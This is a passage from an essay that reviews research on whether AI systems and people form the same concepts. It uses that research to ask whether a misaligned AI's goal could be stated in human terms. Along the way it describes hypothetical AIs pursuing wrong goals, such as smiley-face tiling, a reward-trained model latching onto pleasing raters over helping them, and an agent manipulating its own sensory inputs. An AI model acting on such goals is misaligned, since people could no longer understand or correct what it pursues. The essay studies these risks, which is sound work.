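They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the same kind of data as Huh and colleagues. Calibration lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. They concluded that networks converge on which inputs are close to which, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges.

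Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the calibration can itself remove a trend. The CKA that two networks reach by chance differs from layer to layer, and is highest in layers that spread their activity over many dimensions. If one takes the maximum over layers before calibrating, those layers set the threshold, even if the real match is in other layers. For example, if a small model scores 0.50 with a threshold of 0.20 and a large one scores 0.55 with a threshold of 0.40, their calibrated scores are 0.375 and 0.25, which reverses their order. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the trend kept its direction after calibration.

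Whether global similarity grows with scale is therefore unsettled. The trend in neighbor overlap avoids this problem, because its chance level is the same for every pair of layers. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to show that the shared relations extend beyond close neighbors. For each model, it connects all the inputs by the shortest possible network of links, then counts the links that two models share. This overlap also grew with capability, but it weakened when the links' lengths also had to match. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the shared links join an input to its nearest neighbor, so the result mostly repeats the neighbor-overlap finding.

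### Agreement on categories and on details

In a set of only 1,024 images, the nearest neighbor of a car may be any other vehicle, because the set contains nothing closer. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the set to 15 million. A vision model can then find a car in the same pose, while a language model finds a caption that mentions the same make of car. Both neighbors are reasonable, but they differ. The overlap between one vision model's 10 nearest neighbors and one language model's (k = 10) fell from 0.135 to 0.008. When only the single nearest neighbor was compared (k = 1), it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

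Shi and colleagues object that a fixed k becomes a stricter test as the set grows, because the ten nearest of 15 million inputs are much closer than the ten nearest of 1,024. They attribute at least part of the fall in overlap to this. Koepke and colleagues agree that the scale changes, and they found that overlap was stable when k grew in proportion to the set. But at fixed k, pairs of vision models and pairs of language models still had an overlap between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger sets, so networks can pass the stricter test, at least when they learned from the same kind of data. The similarity between vision and language models is mainly that both divide the world into the same broad categories.

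More detailed descriptions did not close the gap. Koepke and colleagues wrote captions of up to 500 words for photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into classes such as breeds of dog. Agreement between vision and language models improved until the captions reached 100 to 250 words, then leveled off. Measured by correlating all the pairwise distances, this agreement was only 51–58% of that between two vision models. They also tested 55 language models, many newer than those in the 2024 study. The more capable recent models scored higher on benchmarks of reasoning and general knowledge, but their agreement with vision models did not rise above the level reached in the earlier trend.

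In measurements, learned representations agree on broad categories but disagree on details. Broad categories are enough to say roughly what a goal is about, but the diamond maximizer's goal depended on the exact boundary of a concept, where many mismatches are still possible.

### Untrained networks

Similarity between networks of the same kind might come from their design and have little to do with learning. Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 language models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and common misconceptions. They then made the same comparison with untrained copies, whose parameters were still random. The untrained networks were more alike:

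| | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.864 | 0.612 |
| Neighbor overlap | 0.592 | 0.435 |

Usama and Chang infer that shared architecture makes networks similar at the start and that training makes them less similar. They attribute the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data.

The result rules out treating a raw score of 0.6 between two language models as a measure of how much they have both learned, but it doesn't show that they have learned different things. An untrained network can do little more than scramble a sentence, and two scrambled copies of the same sentences may well resemble each other. Trained networks could have a lower score and still share many concepts that untrained ones lack. Architecture is also a poor explanation for agreement between a network given images and one given their captions, since the two have no input in common.

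### Agreement between single features

These scores all apply to whole representations, but a goal concept may be a single feature. Researchers often look for single features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity into many features, with only a few active at a time. Each feature has a direction in the network's activation space, and people can often describe what it responds to.

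If a network had one correct list of features and sparse autoencoders found it, two autoencoders trained on that network would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training autoencoders on one network's activity, using the same data in the same order and changing only the random starting values. They paired the features from two runs to get the best overall match, and counted a pair as shared if the two directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The runs shared 42% of their features for Pythia 160M, a small language model, and 30% for the much larger Llama 3 8B, where each autoencoder had 131,000 features.

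Many of the unshared features were intelligible. For example, one run on Pythia had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. That feature's closest match in the other run responded to characters embedded in longer words. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in any one run had no counterpart in the other eight.

Both runs examined the same network, and therefore the same concepts, so these differences show how much the tool's list depends on chance. Someone searching for a network's goal concept with one autoencoder might miss it, even though a second run would have listed it.

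Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favorable results. They trained 96 autoencoders on the language model GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, and most features reappeared either almost every time or almost never. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns. Automatic descriptions mentioned fragments of words for 39% of them, against 11% of the stable features.

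The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the network's space, though few individual directions matched. Similarly, two surveyors might map the same field using axes that point in different directions, and each could still convert any position from one map to the other. If a goal concept lay in such a region, people might reliably locate the region but still have trouble identifying which combination of directions within it mattered.

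Autoencoders can also help compare different networks. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, found that the sparse features of vision and language models often agreed better than the raw activity. This suggests that some of the disagreement in the raw activity comes from how each network mixes and weights features that both have. They also compared language models with text-embedding models on common English words and found consistently higher agreement for frequent words than for rare ones, so an average over ordinary vocabulary would hide the weaker agreement on rare words.

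The most direct evidence about translation comes from text embeddings, the lists of numbers that models assign to whole passages. A translator between two models' embeddings normally learns from passages that both models have encoded. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, built one without any such pairs and without access to the models that produced the embeddings. This can work only if the two sets of embeddings, plotted as points, have similar shapes. The translated embeddings were close to the ones the second model produced for the same passages, even when the models had different architectures, sizes and training data. They were also accurate enough to reveal sensitive information about the original documents.

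Translating embeddings between the two models is stronger evidence of convergence than a high similarity score, since the translation recovers the content of a particular passage. But both models had learned to represent human text, and a translated embedding can show what a document is about while losing finer features. Translating the embeddings of a system that had never learned from human text would be a harder test.

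### Comparisons with people

Two networks could agree with each other and differ from us, so the argument about wrong goals also needs comparisons with people. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) summarizes one of the largest, by Du and colleagues. They analyzed 4.7 million judgments about 1,854 objects, each picking the odd one out from a small group. The judgments came from people, ChatGPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a model that also takes images. From each source's judgments, the researchers derived 66 dimensions to account for the choices. The models' dimensions were easy to interpret, such as being related to animals or having a fine-grained pattern, and as a whole they aligned strongly with the human ones. The models' dimensions also aligned with activity in brain regions that respond selectively to faces and to places.

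The study starts from the models' answers, so it shows that the models sort objects much as people do but gives only indirect evidence about what happens inside them. A model that had read enough human text could predict which object a person would pick. The objects are also everyday things, where we would expect the most agreement.

Brain scans let researchers compare a model's internal activity with a person's. López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 such studies in *Brain-Language Model Alignment*. Most of the studies fit a linear map from a model's activity to a person's and test how well it predicts the scans. The reviewers consider the evidence broadly favorable to convergence, and several studies found that larger models predicted the brain better. One of the 25, by Lin and colleagues, controlled for width by comparing trained models with untrained ones of the same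 width. The advantage of larger models then shrank or reversed. Gröger and colleagues found a similar problem in comparisons between networks, and it affects the same claim, that similarity grows with scale. Lin and colleagues' result leaves open how much similarity there is at any given size.

### Shared data or a shared world

Nearly all of these systems learned from text, captions and photographs that people made, and the photographs usually show objects that people can see and find interesting. Two networks might develop similar representations because the world has a structure that any learner would find. They might also do so because both learned human habits of describing the world, which would explain why their representations resemble ours too.

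Several of the findings fit the second explanation. Usama and Chang cite work by Li and colleagues (2025), which found that overlap in datasets and tasks is a cause of similarity between models. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data is enough reason to expect the agreement on broad categories. The higher agreement on frequent words fits either explanation, because more examples might bring two learners closer to a real regularity in the world or closer to the way people talk about it.

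In *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), Landau and Keren argue that similarity between two networks does not settle what either of them represents. An internal state that is active whenever a dog is in view might stand for dogs, for a certain pattern of light, or for anything that looks like a dog in poor conditions. Two networks trained on similar photographs might share this state, and in both it might track something about the photographs rather than dogs. To find out what the state represents, one would have to examine what the rest of the network uses it for and what counts as an error in that use.

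Defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that human data is evidence about the world. People talk about trees because trees hold together, persist and affect other things, so a system that learns "tree" from text learns something that people first learned from trees. In the discussion under *Abstractions are not Natural*, an essay that argues against the hypothesis, one defender grants that people share concepts partly because they are similar to each other, but takes the hypothesis to be that their shared environment accounts for more of the agreement rather than less.

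None of the experiments above measures that share. To measure it, researchers would have to vary the data while keeping the world the same. They could train one system on text and photographs and another on, say, radar, chemical sensors and the results of its own actions, then check whether they could recover human concepts from both. This test would still be imperfect, because people choose what to build sensors for.

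For today's language models, the argument about wrong goals does not depend on whether representations agree mainly because of human data or mainly because of the world itself. A model that learned our concepts from our books could still have a goal defined in terms of them. The explanation matters for predicting what happens when training changes. Agreement should be weaker in systems that learn mostly from simulations, scientific instruments or the output of other AIs if it comes mainly from human data, but should persist in those systems if it comes mainly from the world.

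### What would count against the hypothesis

*Abstractions are not Natural* asks when defenders of the natural abstraction hypothesis would accept a difference between two systems' concepts as a refutation. A system with a black-and-white camera will have no concept of blue, but the camera seems to be the reason. A person may have no concept of a laptop because there are none where he lives. A tarantula exposed to plenty of information about Bulgaria would still form no concept of it, because its brain is too small. The essay concludes that we can expect systems' concepts to match only if the systems have similar senses, surroundings, constraints and goals. It adds that so many conditions bring the hypothesis close to the trivial claim that identical systems have identical concepts.

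In the essay's most relevant example, two programs play a game in which they can turn each pixel on a six-by-six grid black or white. They have the same view of the grid and the same limit on code length. One scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. The other scores points for white pixels around the rim and black pixels in the inner square. The essay predicts that the first will develop the concepts "top half" and "bottom half", and the second "rim" and "inner square". Nothing in the grid favors either pair of concepts, so the difference comes entirely from the programs' goals.

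A defender in the comments agrees that systems need to live in mostly the same environment, but says they don't need the same senses, goals or constraints. Their senses can differ if they are capable enough, since people cannot see radio waves but found the concept useful once their science had advanced. Their goals and constraints can differ if these reward general-purpose ability and the systems achieve it. The defender says that finding that such systems don't converge would be one of the clearest ways to falsify the hypothesis.

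The reasoning is that a general agent must handle whatever comes up, and using natural abstractions takes by far the least computation. Simulating every particle instead would take an enormous amount. A narrow program, like those in the pixel game, needs only a few of the available abstractions, and its goal determines which. Another commenter adds that if both programs played on one board, each would have to learn the other's concepts to predict the other's moves.

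This makes the hypothesis testable in principle, but if two systems had different concepts, a defender could always say that one of them was not yet general enough. For a fair test, experimenters would need to choose a measure of generality beforehand, such as equal success at predicting a wide range of events. If two systems trained for very different purposes both met that standard, and their concepts still could not be translated into each other at a usable length, that would be strong evidence against the hypothesis.

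The same defender also predicts that the natural abstractions in an environment form a discrete set. Weaker agents may use different parts of the set, but concepts should not vary smoothly from one agent to the next. The unstable autoencoder features don't contradict this prediction, which is about different agents. Different autoencoder runs divide the same region in different ways, but they all describe one network. Comparing language models is not much of a test either, because their data, objectives and architectures are similar, and a test would need to vary these.

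In the pixel game, neither program would have the concepts needed to describe the other's goal, but people can describe both goals in a few words. The example therefore weakens premise 1 by showing that goals can shape concepts, but neither goal is alien.

### What an average can miss

Even if two networks were very similar, one could have a goal concept that the other lacks. Suppose that each network has 1,000 independent features of equal strength, and that they share 999 of them. With enough inputs, their centered kernel alignment (CKA) is 0.999. One network's unshared feature could still be the one that defines its goal.

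Most of the scores also measure how networks encode inputs, whereas a goal affects what a system decides to do. Usama and Chang divided each model at the first layer where one could predict better than chance whether its answer would be correct. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They also trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's activity whether it would answer correctly, then applied it to the others. It was right 66% of the time, compared with 63% for always guessing the more common outcome. Deleting the directions that carried this information changed only 1.5% of answers in one test and 5.5% in another. So several networks can share a feature that has little influence on what they do, and comparing representations will not show which features have more.

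The choice of inputs also matters. Gerasimov and colleagues judged features by their effect on average prediction, which gives little weight to features that are rarely active. But a goal might depend on a condition that almost never arises in ordinary text or photographs. A feature that responded to one input in a million would have about a 0.1% chance of being active even once among 1,024 image-caption pairs, so a comparison on those pairs would almost certainly give the same score whether or not both networks had it.

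## Concepts on which humans and AIs should agree least

A similarity score averages over many concepts, so it can hide strong agreement on some kinds and weak agreement on others. Agreement should be weak on concepts whose boundaries depend on the mind that uses them, and on concepts that a capable AI has formed but no person has yet. If an AI's goal were built on either kind of concept, sharing our concepts of trees and chairs would do little to make that goal expressible.

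### Reflective concepts

In his reply under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky expects humans and AIs to agree more on some kinds of concepts than on others. He wouldn't be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons inside an AI, since these belong to the purely predictive part of modeling nature. He expects less agreement on concepts about actions and what they make possible, and the least on what he calls reflective concepts, which mix facts about the world with facts about the mind doing the thinking.

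Yudkowsky's example is "easy to understand". People call a proof easy if they can follow it with little effort, and an AI may have nothing that corresponds to effort. He suggests that it might instead sort problems by how well seven different kinds of method work on them, or might only separate what it can predict from what it can't. He then partly withdraws the example, because "easy to understand" may be general enough for some translation to exist. But he also counts human values and corrigibility as heavily reflective, and people would especially want an AI to share those concepts.

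An ordinary concept can be written as a function of the thing being classified, f(x), and a reflective one as a function of both the thing and a mind, f(x, m). For example, multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is easy for a computer and hard for a person. If each uses itself as m, they will classify the same problems differently even though they agree about every fact. A participant in the discussion lists "apple", "gluon" and "marriage" as concepts that are not reflective. Someone else doubts that "marriage" belongs on the list, because after a civil divorce and a Catholic annulment, a priest might say that a couple had never been married, while other people would say that they had.

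Another commenter replies that a reflective concept can always be restated as facts about the speaker. What humans find easy is a fact about humans, and a person could learn what an extraterrestrial species finds easy without finding the same things easy. This seems right, because once m is fixed as "human", f(x, human) is a complicated but ordinary empirical matter that any mind studying people can learn.

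The same applies when people try to understand a machine's reflective concepts. Suppose an AI's goal were to fill the world with things that are easy for it to process. That description is short and accurate, but it refers to the AI, so people couldn't tell which things the AI would make without also knowing what it finds easy. If the answer were "whatever method four can handle", they could express the goal only as well as they could describe method four.

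### Poisons and smiles

Yudkowsky's view goes back to two essays from 2008. In *Unnatural Categories*, his main example is poison. To separate hemlock and cyanide from carrots and water, one has to give them to people and see who dies, because examining the substances isn't enough. This test is simple as long as everyone agrees on who is dead. But suppose one poison destroys a kidney and another destroys nearly all the neurons in the brain while leaving the body breathing. Most people would call only the second one fatal. Both destroy an organ, and good predictions don't require a line between them. People draw the line because they care more about brains than kidneys. Yudkowsky calls a category unnatural if its boundary depends sensitively on the exact values of whoever draws it.

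A boundary of this kind can stay undecided for centuries. Terri Schiavo was an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to withdraw her life support. Nobody in ancient Greece had to decide whether such a patient was alive, because she would soon have died. Yudkowsky points out that pictures of living and dead Greeks therefore contain no information about her case. An AI that learned the concept "alive" from those pictures would still classify her as alive or dead, but nothing in its examples would make its answer match ours.

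The companion essay, Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (2008), criticizes Bill Hibbard's 2001 proposal. Hibbard wanted to train machines to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then build the result into more intelligent machines as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might cover the galaxy in molecule-sized smiley faces. Hibbard replied indignantly that smiley faces would not fool a superintelligence.

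Yudkowsky responds that telling a molecular smiley from a human face is trivial, and that the difficulty lies in deciding whether the difference matters. Suppose the training examples were three smiles, along with some frowns, cats, a boat and a car. A concept of "smile" could fit all of them whether or not it included molecular smileys. People immediately reject the concept that includes them because they know what Hibbard wanted the category for. If they were sorting artworks, they might well say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint.

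Even an ordinary concept can become unnatural when it is used as a goal. People check whether something is a paperclip by trying to hold papers together with it, and that test is good enough because nobody values paperclips for their own sake. Someone who did would have to decide whether a paperclip-shaped molecule counted as a real paperclip, which no experiment could settle.

The essays explain how an AI could miss the goal people meant to give it. The goals it ends up with in their examples are bizarre but can be put into words. A machine could be harder to understand if it adjusted the boundaries of its concepts over time, as people have done with "fatal". Each adjustment would reflect something the machine cared about, and people would have to learn all of these things to state its goal correctly.

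### Predicting people requires modeling their values

A commenter under Wentworth's post argues that an AI would have the concept of human values. Those values depend on what goes on inside people, but so does all human behavior. Anyone who wants to predict that behavior efficiently will find it useful to represent what people are trying to achieve. The commenter extends this argument to values that people do not hold yet. Watching a young cousin grow up, he finds it possible and useful to guess what the cousin will later care about.

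One objection is that what people pursue is often very different from what they say they value. The commenter expects a good predictor to represent both. Knowing what people would want if they had thought harder helps to predict their failed attempts to explain it, just as knowing the right answer to a mathematics problem helps a teacher predict students' mistakes.

Language models provide some support. Asked whether it would be good to make tiny molecular smiley faces, a language model says no. So a system that has learned from human writing can put at least this boundary where we would, which counts against the pessimism of 2008 about what an AI could pick up from examples. (The case is a weak test, since the model may have read the debate about it.)

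But the argument only shows that the AI will have the concept as part of its knowledge about humans. The commenter accepts this, and sees little reason to expect that an AI's representation of human values will, by default, relate to its own values in a way we would like. The reply therefore answers Yudkowsky's doubt that an AI would have the concept, but not his separate doubt that training could aim an AI at it.

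In principle, researchers could distinguish the two roles by finding the AI's internal variable for what people value and altering it. If the AI then made worse predictions about people but kept pursuing the same outcomes, the variable was only part of its model of humans. If it began to pursue different outcomes even when it did not need to predict anyone, the variable was probably part of its goal.

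Cases like Schiavo's also weaken the prediction argument. A model that had only memorized which bodies people call dead would have no basis for predicting how they would classify her. To predict that, it would need to model the reasoning by which people extend their values to new cases, including the arguments that might change their minds. A very capable predictor might do this.

### The things people care about

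Wentworth distinguishes the things humans care about from "human values" as a single concept. He once gave about a 70% chance that the natural abstraction hypothesis is true and that the things we care about are natural abstractions. He later raised this to at least 85%. He is less certain that human values as a single concept is a natural abstraction, mainly because values differ so much between cultures.

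Liberty shows the difference. People disagree about why liberty matters and how much of anything else they would give up for it, but they couldn't have the argument without roughly the same concept of liberty. In a very simple model, a person's values are a weighted sum,

V = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ,

where each c is something the person cares about, such as liberty, health or the company of friends, and each w is how much it matters to them. Many different minds might form the c's because they are useful for describing the world. The environment does not determine the weights, however, so V can vary from one person to the next even if everyone shares every c.

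If an AI's goal used the same c's with different weights, people could state it, as long as there were not too many terms. So Wentworth's higher figure is more relevant to wrong goals, because it concerns the parts from which a goal might be made. Yudkowsky would object that some of the parts are reflective too. As examples, one participant in the discussion says that much of what people value is their own emotional states, and that they also want some control over their own futures. By contrast, the goal of a robot that minimizes the amount of blue in the universe refers to the robot only to the extent that the robot is blue.

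### Teaching grandmasters new concepts

Researchers can use chess programs to look for concepts that people do not have yet. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, so it cannot have learned the concepts it shares with human players from human games. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, found many strong correspondences between its internal representations and human chess concepts, none of which were present in the network before training. This is better evidence for convergence than most comparisons of language models, because shared data cannot explain the match. But AlphaZero and human players face the same board, rules and objective, so they have more in common than two minds in the open world would.

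*Natural Categories Update* argues that neural networks readily learn the concepts people can explain in a few words or pictures. A commenter on the essay predicts that self-taught systems will be harder to interpret than those trained on human data. He expects the difficulty to jump just as AI passes the human level, where human examples run out. AlphaZero is well past that level in chess.

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched it for concepts that human players lack. They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's activity. Before moving, AlphaZero explores many continuations and prefers some to others. If it prefers a line of play because the line builds up some property, then activity along v should be at least as high at each step of that line as at the same step of an inferior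 one:

v · zₜ⁺ ≥ v · zₜ⁻ for every step t,

where zₜ⁺ is the network's activity at step t of the preferred line and zₜ⁻ is its activity in the inferior line. For plans that avoid something, the inequality runs the other way. Many directions satisfy these conditions, so the researchers chose the one whose entries had the smallest total size, which favors directions that involve few of the network's units.

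Many of the resulting candidates were familiar ideas or applied to only one position. To find the useful ones, Schut and colleagues tried to teach each concept to a weaker version of AlphaZero that initially chose the same move as the full version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others, which removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then tried to reconstruct each remaining direction from the activity in AlphaZero's network, first on grandmasters' games and then on AlphaZero's own, and kept only the concepts they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games. That removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in every 100 original candidates.

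Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn some of the surviving concepts. Each attempted four puzzles per concept, studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's continuations, and then attempted a new set. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
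| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept and acknowledge that the grandmasters may partly have learned to look for strange moves in general. The researchers compared teaching a concept with teaching from random positions when the students were networks, but not when they were grandmasters.

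In one puzzle that illustrates the new ideas, the grandmaster made a natural developing move with his bishop. AlphaZero moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn and weakening the king's defenses. It then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had chosen. A few moves later it gave up its queen for a knight and a bishop, a sacrifice that works only because of that pawn. Human players knew each element, but the combination surprised them. The grandmaster who studied this concept improved from solving 0 of 4 puzzles to 2 of 4.

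The researchers found it hard to say exactly what the puzzles for this concept had in common, so they taught it from examples. They note that any description in words will resemble ideas people already have, and that a truly new concept may need a new term. The grandmasters' improvement suggests that people can learn some concepts they lacked, but it does not show that they could state them. If a machine's goal used such a concept, people might have to name it and teach it by example, much as children learn what "blue" means. Whether that made the goal expressible would depend on how accurately people could apply the name to new cases, and getting two puzzles out of four right is not very accurate.

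The selection process also favored concepts that were easy to teach, so the results don't show how many of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn. The test for novelty was also indirect, because it only used activity in AlphaZero's own network. A "new" concept is one that human games rarely activate in that network, and some player may have thought of it before.

Every concept in the study concerned how to win at chess. Any beginner understands AlphaZero's goal, which is to win. So a system can use unfamiliar concepts to pursue a familiar goal, at least when its designers define winning for it.

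### Whether concepts become more alien with ability

*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the AlphaZero study, suggests that AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours because it has different objectives, time and computing capacity. If so, the gap might widen as systems gain more time and computing capacity. Wentworth expects that even an AI's unfamiliar concepts will be of a kind that people can use, until hardware becomes so large that the AI can handle abstractions that would not fit in a human brain.

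Chris Olah, a researcher known for studying the insides of neural networks, has proposed a more detailed pattern. Hubinger (2019) describes it in *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* and warns that the account is his own interpretation. Very simple models, such as a straight line fitted to data, are easy to understand. Somewhat larger models are confusing because they lack the capacity to represent the concepts they need and use muddled substitutes. As models improve further, their concepts become clearer. Olah's example is InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that is easier to interpret than the less advanced AlexNet. He expected this trend to continue until around human level, after which models would use concepts that were "still crisp but now quite alien".

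In 2019, some evidence supported the rising part of this curve, but the final fall was a guess. Hubinger thinks the fall may only reflect the limits of an unaided human reader. If other AI systems helped people understand a model, the curve might level off or keep rising. The fall may also come late, because whatever has kept people from forming a concept, such as a shortage of data or computing power, may hold back an AI of similar ability too.

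Chess has since provided some relevant evidence. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a network with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching ahead. They tested how accurately they could detect six human concepts, such as control of the center, from the activity in the network's layers. Accuracy was up to about 85% in the early layers but had typically fallen to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Guessing would give 50%. They conclude that the representations used to win games diverge from those that match human thinking.

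Lomasov and colleagues compared layers within a single model, whereas Olah's claim is about what happens from one model to a more capable one, so this result doesn't test the end of his curve, though it looks similar. Early layers are close to a description of the board, so they should retain the information needed to recognize a pawn structure. Later layers have to choose a move and may discard whatever they no longer need. Even if a concept is harder to detect there, an alien one hasn't necessarily replaced it.

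A second experiment suggests that even the early agreement was partly superficial. In Chess960, the pieces on the back rank start in a random order, so memorized openings are useless. Lomasov and colleagues trained their best detection method on ordinary chess and tested it on 240 Chess960 positions. Accuracy fell by 4 to 11 percentage points, depending on the concept. For outposts, which are squares where a knight is hard to dislodge, it fell from 84% to 72%. The network also plays much worse at Chess960, so it may have learned a version of each concept that works mainly in familiar positions. Such concepts would be closer to the muddled ones in the middle of Olah's curve than to the alien ones at its end.

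To test the final fall directly, researchers would need a series of models trained the same way, ranging from well below human ability to well above it. They would then measure how much of each model's decision-making people could explain using concepts they had or could learn.

### Minds at other scales

Physics gives another reason to expect unfamiliar concepts. Different theories apply at different scales, and a concept that is indispensable at one scale may be useless at another. A single molecule has no temperature in the everyday sense. Rock is solid to a builder, but deep inside the Earth it flows over millions of years. A bacterium that stops swimming comes to rest almost instantly because drag is so strong compared with its momentum, so a mind at that scale would have little use for the concept of coasting. Everyday human concepts come from objects we can see and handle and events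 that last between a moment and a lifetime, which is a narrow range of scales. A mind that sensed and acted at other scales might find other concepts as natural as we find "chair".

The theory of natural latents allows two minds to both find natural abstractions and still share few of them, because pieces of the world a micron apart have different things in common from pieces a mile apart. Each mind could, in principle, learn the other's concepts.

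Nobody can feel a continent move or see an electron, but geologists and chemists use instruments and mathematics to reason about both. A geologist would soon understand an AI's goal about the flow of rock in the Earth's mantle. A goal would be harder to state if it concerned a scale that people had barely studied, or a range between two theories where neither gives a short summary. For example, trading programs that act within millionths of a second could respond to patterns that appear and vanish before any trader notices them. People could record these patterns and study them slowly, but only if they knew to look for them.

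The argument applies less to systems that learn mainly from human writing, which describes the world at human scales. It would apply more to an AI that learned by controlling chemical reactions or markets directly, because its data and actions would both favor a different scale.

### When the ontology under a goal changes

A goal can also become hard to understand after training, if the AI replaces the concepts that define the goal. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis. He imagines an agent that has learned classical physics and aims to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear in the model at all. Before it can plan, it has to work out what its old goal means in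 the new terms.

One way to avoid the crisis is to define the goal by what the agent senses, because its possible sensory inputs stay the same when its theory changes. De Blanc rejects this, since designers care about the world itself and such an agent might manipulate its own inputs. He looks instead for a map φ that takes each state in the new ontology to a state in the old one, or to a probability for each of several old states. The value of a new state is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

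U_new(s) = Σ φ(r | s) × U_old(r), summed over the old states r.

His example is an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations.

To choose φ, de Blanc also defines a map in the opposite direction and tests how well each model can reproduce the other's predictions. If one translates a location from the new model into the old, predicts the result of a step there, and translates that result back, the prediction should be nearly the same as the new model's own. The predictions about what the agent will see should also match. A computer search that adjusts both maps to reduce the mismatch found several solutions. The best of ten runs gave the following map, with probabilities rounded.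 The last two rows show the values of the new locations under de Blanc's goal and under a different goal, "stand in the second location from the left".

| New location | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old location | 1 | 2 | 2 or 3, half each | 3 | 4 |
| Value if the goal is the right end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal is the second location | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The original goal is still for the agent to stand at the right end. The other goal becomes blurred, because the middle of the longer corridor now counts as half a success. The two goals change differently because the agent can see when it is at an end, while the inner locations all look alike and differ only in their number of steps from the ends.

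Wentworth and Lorell's theorem gives reason to expect that goals based on natural latents, such as temperature, will survive a change of theory if the old and new theories agree about the relevant observations. But agents usually replace a theory because the new one predicts something better.

de Blanc presents his method as a starting point. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the computation becomes impractical for large ones. An AI that revised its ontology many times would also need a chain of such maps, and people who understood the original goal would have to follow every one of them to know what the goal had become. A goal that started out expressible could turn into an alien one in this way, even if no single revision changed much.

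For reflective and unnatural concepts, the structure of the two models may not be enough to determine how to translate a concept from one to the other. De Blanc's method splits the middle location evenly because nothing in either corridor favors one side. Similarly, when new technology produced patients like Terri Schiavo, it was unclear whether the old concept of being alive applied to them, and people argued about what they valued in a life. An AI with different values could decide the same cases differently.

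## How training ties a goal to a concept

An AI's ontology can include human kindness, the rules of cricket and the melting point of tungsten without its goal involving any of them. Whether a wrong goal is expressible depends on which concept training connects to what the system tries to achieve. Language models go through two main stages of training. In pretraining, the network learns to predict a vast body of text. In post-training, developers train it further to behave as they want, often by rewarding some answers over others. Pretraining supplies most of the concepts, and post-training could then attach a goal to one of them.

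### From a reward to a goal concept

Suppose that developers reward a model for helpful answers, as judged by human raters. The process might go like this:

1. Pretraining has already given the network features for helping someone, pleasing someone and sounding confident, because all three are useful for predicting what people write.
2. The rewards fit more than one of these features. An answer that helps usually also pleases the rater and sounds confident.
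3. Each training step changes the network slightly, in the direction that raises the reward fastest. If a feature is already strongly active on good answers, a small change in how the network uses it has a large effect, so its influence on behavior grows first.
4. Once that feature earns high rewards, there is little pressure to use a different one or build a new one.

A toy calculation shows how lopsided the result can be. Suppose the network scores each answer by adding up the activity of two features, a_A and a_B, each multiplied by an adjustable weight:

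score = w_A × a_A + w_B × a_B.

In training, both features are active on good answers and inactive on bad ones, but A has a strength of 3 and B a strength of 1. A good answer should score 1. Many pairs of weights achieve this, including one that gives A zero weight. But if both weights start at zero, gradient descent, the standard training method, changes each in proportion to its feature's strength, so w_A is always three times w_B. Training ends with w_A = 0.3 and w_B = 0.1, and A contributes 90% of the score. If B had a strength of only 0.01, because the network had barely begun to form it, it would contribute about 1/90,000 as much as A.

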